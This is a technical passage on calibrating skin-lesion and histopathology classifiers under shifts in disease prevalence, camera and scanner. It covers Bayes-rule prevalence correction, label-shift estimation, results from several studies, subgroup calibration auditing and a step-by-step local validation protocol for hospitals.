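In the third kind of shift, each disease looks the same in the images but becomes more or less common. For example, a melanoma clinic sees far more melanomas than a general practice. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) tests a change of site and a change in the mix of cancer grades separately, but both usually happen at once when a hospital adopts a network trained elsewhere.

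### Correcting for disease frequency

Suppose half of the lesions in a collection are melanomas, and a calibrated network gives a photograph a 30% probability of melanoma, or odds of 3 to 7. At a clinic where one lesion in twenty is a melanoma, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. Applying Bayes' rule as in the earlier PatchCamelyon example, we multiply 3/7 by 1/19 and get odds of 3 to 133, or a probability of 2.2%.

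At the 4.8% biopsy threshold from the earlier example, the uncorrected score leads to a biopsy and the corrected one does not. Among 1,000 such lesions at the new clinic, about 22 would be melanomas. Biopsying all 1,000 would give a loss of 978 units, compared with 440 for biopsying none.

With more diagnoses, let r_k be the frequency of diagnosis k at the new clinic divided by its frequency in the training collection. The corrected probability is

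new p_k = r_k × p_k / (r_1 × p_1 + … + r_K × p_K)

In the example, r is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 for melanoma and 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 for harmless lesions. Applying the formula is equivalent to adding log r_k to the logit for each class k, an adjustment that temperature scaling cannot make.

The formula assumes that images of each diagnosis look the same in both places and that only the proportions of the diagnoses differ. This assumption is reasonable where the disease determines the appearance, but it fails when the camera changes or when a screening programme finds melanomas earlier, while they are smaller and fainter. It can also fail when classes are broad. If "harmless" lesions are mostly moles at one clinic and mostly keratoses at another, the typical harmless lesion looks different at each clinic, even though moles and keratoses each look the same at both. Using a separate class for each diagnosis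 avoids this problem.

A clinic may not know its own frequencies, because nobody removes most harmless lesions. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, use an older algorithm that estimates these frequencies from unlabelled images. It starts with the training frequencies, corrects every forecast with the formula above, and averages the corrected forecasts to get new frequencies. It repeats the correction and averaging until the frequencies settle.

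For example, a calibrated network trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions might give every lesion a melanoma score of either 80% or 20%. At a clinic where 10% of lesions are melanomas, 26% of all lesions would get the higher score. The estimated frequency of melanomas would start at 50%, fall to 36%, 27% and 22%, and eventually settle at the correct 10%.

The algorithm assumes that the network was calibrated before the shift. In tests on handwritten digits, everyday photographs and retinal images, Alexandari and colleagues got the best results after a correction that included an offset for each class. Plain temperature scaling tended to do worse, possibly because its average forecasts still differed from the true class frequencies. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities. The estimated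 class frequencies became less accurate as calibration worsened, especially with underconfident forecasts, but they were still far more accurate than the uncorrected ones.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that, across 30 medical image classification tasks, miscalibration grew with the change in class frequencies. Temperature scaling was not enough to correct it. A multiplier and offsets did better when the fit weighted each old calibration image to reflect the new frequencies. An extension, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), found that the new frequencies could be estimated accurately from the data, so this correction needs no new labels.

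### From dermoscopes to smartphones

The fullest recent test on skin lesions changes the camera and the disease frequencies together. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, trained a network on HAM10000 and Derm7pt, a smaller collection with dermoscopic images. The network combines a CNN with a small transformer and uses patient details such as age, sex and the lesion's location. It classifies each lesion as basal cell carcinoma, melanoma, naevus or benign keratosis.

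The researchers then tested the network on 1,376 smartphone photographs from PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection kept out of all training and tuning. They trained it with five random seeds. They corrected the probabilities by fitting a separate temperature for each diagnosis, using only images from the source collections (HAM10000 and Derm7pt).

| Measure (average of five seeds) | Source test images | PAD-UFES-20 |
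|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.3% | 66.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 76.5% | 61.9% |
| ECE before scaling | 6.1% | 21.1% |
| ECE after scaling | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| Log loss before scaling | 0.516 | 1.490 |
| Log loss after scaling | 0.431 | 1.158 |
| Brier score before scaling | 0.262 | 0.546 |
| Brier score after scaling | 0.227 | 0.542 |

Scaling nearly halved the ECE on both the source and the smartphone images, but the ECE on the smartphone images after scaling was still almost twice that on the source images before scaling. It also varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with 0.4 on the source images.

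On the smartphone images, the uncorrected network had a higher log loss than the 1.386 a model would get by giving each of the four diagnoses 25%. Scaling brought the log loss below that level, mostly by softening the network's most extreme errors. The Brier score hardly changed, so the forecasts as a whole came little closer to the true diagnoses. Unlike a single temperature, separate temperatures can also reorder the diagnoses, and the average AUROC on these images fell from 0.880 to 0.870.

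Melanoma shows how differently two measures can describe the same predictions:

| Melanoma | Source test images | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 41% |
| Precision | 52% | 21% |
| F1 | 58% | 27% |

The network ranked lesions as accurately in the smartphone images as in the source images, and AUROC depends only on this ranking. F1 depends on which lesions the network labels as melanoma and on how common melanoma is.

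Only 52 of the PAD-UFES-20 lesions in this test are melanomas. At 41% sensitivity, the network detects about 21 of them. It also wrongly flags 6.5% of the other 1,324 lesions, about 86, so only a fifth of the lesions it flags are melanomas. If melanomas made up 14% of the lesions, as in the source collections, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give an F1 of about 46%. More than half of the fall in F1 from 58% to 27% therefore comes from melanoma being rarer.

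The rest comes from missed melanomas. On average, the network labelled 43% of the 52 as naevi. Since the AUROC did not fall, a lower cut-off or an offset for melanoma could recover some of these cases, but would also cause more false alarms. Choosing either would require labelled smartphone images.

To see how much the disease frequencies mattered, Shakir and colleagues repeatedly drew 52 images of each diagnosis from both test sets. The gap in average F1 over the four diagnoses shrank from 19.4 to 14.8 points, so frequency explains about a quarter of it. Differences in cameras, patients and labelling could all contribute to the rest.

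The network's confidence also became less useful for identifying its errors. A referral rule fitted on the source images accepted 32% of the source test cases, with an accuracy of 97.9%, but only 11.5% of the smartphone images, with an accuracy of 93.0%. In a separate test with one of the five trained networks, confidence was no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) at separating 362 photographs of diagnoses outside its list from ordinary test images, so a clinic can't rely on low confidence to reveal that a lesion is unfamiliar.

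A change of hospital can do similar damage even when both hospitals use dermoscopes. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023), in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, trained nine ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks to tell melanomas from naevi on images from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland. The networks' Brier scores and log losses were worse on images from New York and Sydney. An uncorrected ResNet-34 classified 711 of the 830 New York lesions with more than 90% confidence, and was right on 73% of those. After temperature scaling fitted on images from the original hospitals, it classified only 330 with that much confidence, and was right on 81% of them.

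Hekler and colleagues then used test-time augmentation, averaging the logits over each photograph and four slightly altered copies before scaling. This left 310 lesions above 90% confidence, of which the network classified 83% correctly. The network was better calibrated than the uncorrected version, but still overconfident on these lesions by at least seven percentage points.

### New scanners and noisy labels in histology

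*Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* (Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of estimating the uncertainty of a network's predictions. The study used 50 lymph-node slides from five Dutch clinics with three scanners, and a ResNet-34 that classified tiles as tumour or healthy. It tested a single network, an ensemble of five, test-time augmentation, Monte Carlo dropout (averaging several runs while randomly switching off parts of the network) and variational inference, a way of training a Bayesian network.

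These are their results on test slides from new clinics with new scanners. Each figure is a median over slides and five training runs.

| Method | ECE, familiar clinics | ECE, new clinics and scanners | Balanced accuracy, new clinics and scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet-34 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 74.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.014 | 0.039 | 79.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.014 | 0.047 | 73.5% |
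| Variational inference | 0.017 | 0.049 | 69.6% |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.016 | 0.058 | 73.2% |

The ECE at least doubled for all five methods, and the plain network and the ensemble did best. When the new clinics used a scanner that was already in the training data, the ECE rose much less, from 0.026 to 0.032 for the single network.

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend ensembles, which is sensible for accuracy, but the evidence that they improve calibration at new clinics is weak. They also built ensembles of the other three methods, and across both kinds of shift, an ensemble had a lower ECE than its single counterpart in five of eight comparisons, mostly by tiny margins. Test-time augmentation, which helped on skin lesions, was the worst of the five methods here. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the two studies used different alterations and only one also fitted a temperature.

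All these ECEs look small partly because most tiles are healthy and easy to classify, and errors on the rarer tumour tiles barely affect the average. The benchmark also uses only one architecture, so it can't show whether a DenseNet or a WideResNet would have performed better.

Wrong training labels hurt calibration too. Adding tumour tiles that the tumour barely touches to the training set raised the single network's ECE on the original test tiles from 0.018 to 0.053, although accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.1%. Randomly flipping a quarter of the training labels caused a large rise in ECE, while accuracy stayed near 96%. This is expected, because a network that learns the flipped labels faithfully should be about 75% confident, and so underconfident by about 20 points on correctly labelled test data. Ensembles did not reliably help.

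Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that foundation models still give different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. They propose adding a loss during fine-tuning to reduce this. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* trains small add-on layers on matching tiles from several scanners and stains, without labels. More stable features should help calibration, but only a calibration test at a new hospital can confirm this. Standardising the stain colours is simpler, but *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement* concludes that its effect on accuracy is limited and suggests that ensembles trained on diverse data may be more robust.

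### Calibration by skin tone, age and sex

A model can be calibrated for a clinic's patients as a whole but miscalibrated for some groups of them. Suppose 1,000 patients each get a melanoma probability of 10%, and 100 of them have melanoma. If the risk is 8% for 900 of these patients and 28% for the other 100, then 10% is right on average but far too low for the smaller group. A clinic with a 17% biopsy threshold would biopsy none of the 1,000 and miss 28 melanomas in the smaller group.

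Skin tone is a concern because many skin-cancer collections consist mostly of images of lighter skin, as *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* points out. But the usual calibration measures can show a gap where none exists. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, trained a VGG-19 network to separate malignant from benign lesions in PAD-UFES-20, which records skin tone for 1,494 images. Several measures, averaged over 25 runs, looked worse for patients with dark skin. When the researchers reduced the light-skinned group to the size of the dark-skinned group, the differences disappeared.

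The cause is the upward bias of ECE on small samples. If a perfectly calibrated network gives every lesion a confidence of 80%, its ECE will average about 0.02 on 280 images but 0.09 on 14. Those sample sizes differ by a factor of 20, which is about the ratio of light-skin to dark-skin images in the collection. Ricci Lara and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. It was strongest for well-calibrated models, so an audit is most likely to mislead after a laboratory has corrected its network's calibration.

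This doesn't show that the network was equally well calibrated for both groups, because about 70 images of dark skin can reveal only a very large difference. For groups this small, the researchers suggest measuring how much a fitted correction improves the log loss or Brier score, since this measure depends less on sample size.

The smartphone study by Shakir and colleagues adds figures for age and sex, after scaling:

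| Group in PAD-UFES-20 | Images | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 510 | 12.7% |
| Men | 509 | 14.5% |
| Under 40 | 209 | 6.7% |
| 40 to 59 | 467 | 18.8% |
| 60 and over | 700 | 9.9% |

The difference between women and men is well within the variation between seeds. The age difference is larger, and sample size can't explain it, because the smallest group has the lowest ECE. But all five seeds use the same patients, so they provide little evidence about whether the pattern would recur elsewhere. The youngest group's low ECE also provides almost no evidence about how well calibrated the melanoma probabilities are for young patients, because three-quarters of the group's lesions are naevi and only two are melanomas.

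*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found gaps of less than 2% between age groups and between the sexes on 32,259 skin images, but did not measure calibration on those images.

### A local test before use

A hospital can find out how far to trust a network's probabilities by running the network on its own patients for a while without showing doctors the results.

1. Collect consecutive cases from every camera or scanner in use. Include lesions that nobody removes, with a follow-up visit to establish the diagnosis. A test on biopsied lesions alone would contain too many melanomas.

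2. Plan the sample around the rarest dangerous diagnosis. If 5% of lesions are melanomas, 1,000 lesions contain about 50, and chance alone will move that count by about 7 either way. To check scores near a biopsy threshold of 5% to within one percentage point (one standard error), the hospital needs about 475 lesions with scores in that range.

3. Divide the patients into two groups, one for fitting a correction and one for testing it.

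4. Add up the predicted melanoma probabilities and compare the total with the number of melanomas found. Repeat this for the other dangerous diagnoses, for each device, and for each patient group large enough to judge.

5. Choose a correction that suits the fault and the amount of data. If only the disease frequencies differ, the formula above may be enough. If the confidence is too high throughout, a temperature needs few images. Hekler and colleagues found that the results of temperature scaling barely changed when they cut the calibration set from 1,000 skin images to 100, while isotonic regression got much worse. Their 100 images came from an evenly mixed set, though, and an offset for melanoma needs a few dozen local melanomas.

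6. Test the corrected network on the second group of patients, using log loss and the clinic's own biopsy threshold. Keep the correction only if it does better than the original probabilities.

Once the network is in use, the hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes a scanner, camera, stain or software version, or begins to receive different patients. Pathology laboratories can also use a tool such as HistoQC to detect folds, pen marks and blurred areas on slides before the network analyses them.

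Routine counts of confirmed melanomas help detect other changes that nobody planned. If the network predicts 25 melanomas among a month's 500 lesions, a count from about 15 to 35 is consistent with chance. A count outside that range, or several months in a row on the same side of 25, is a reason to retest. The average predicted probability is available sooner because it needs no diagnoses. If it rises from 5% to 9%, the clinic may be seeing more melanomas, or a new camera may be making moles look suspicious. The unlabelled method of estimating frequencies would estimate a higher melanoma frequency in both cases, so the hospital needs new confirmed diagnoses to tell them apart.
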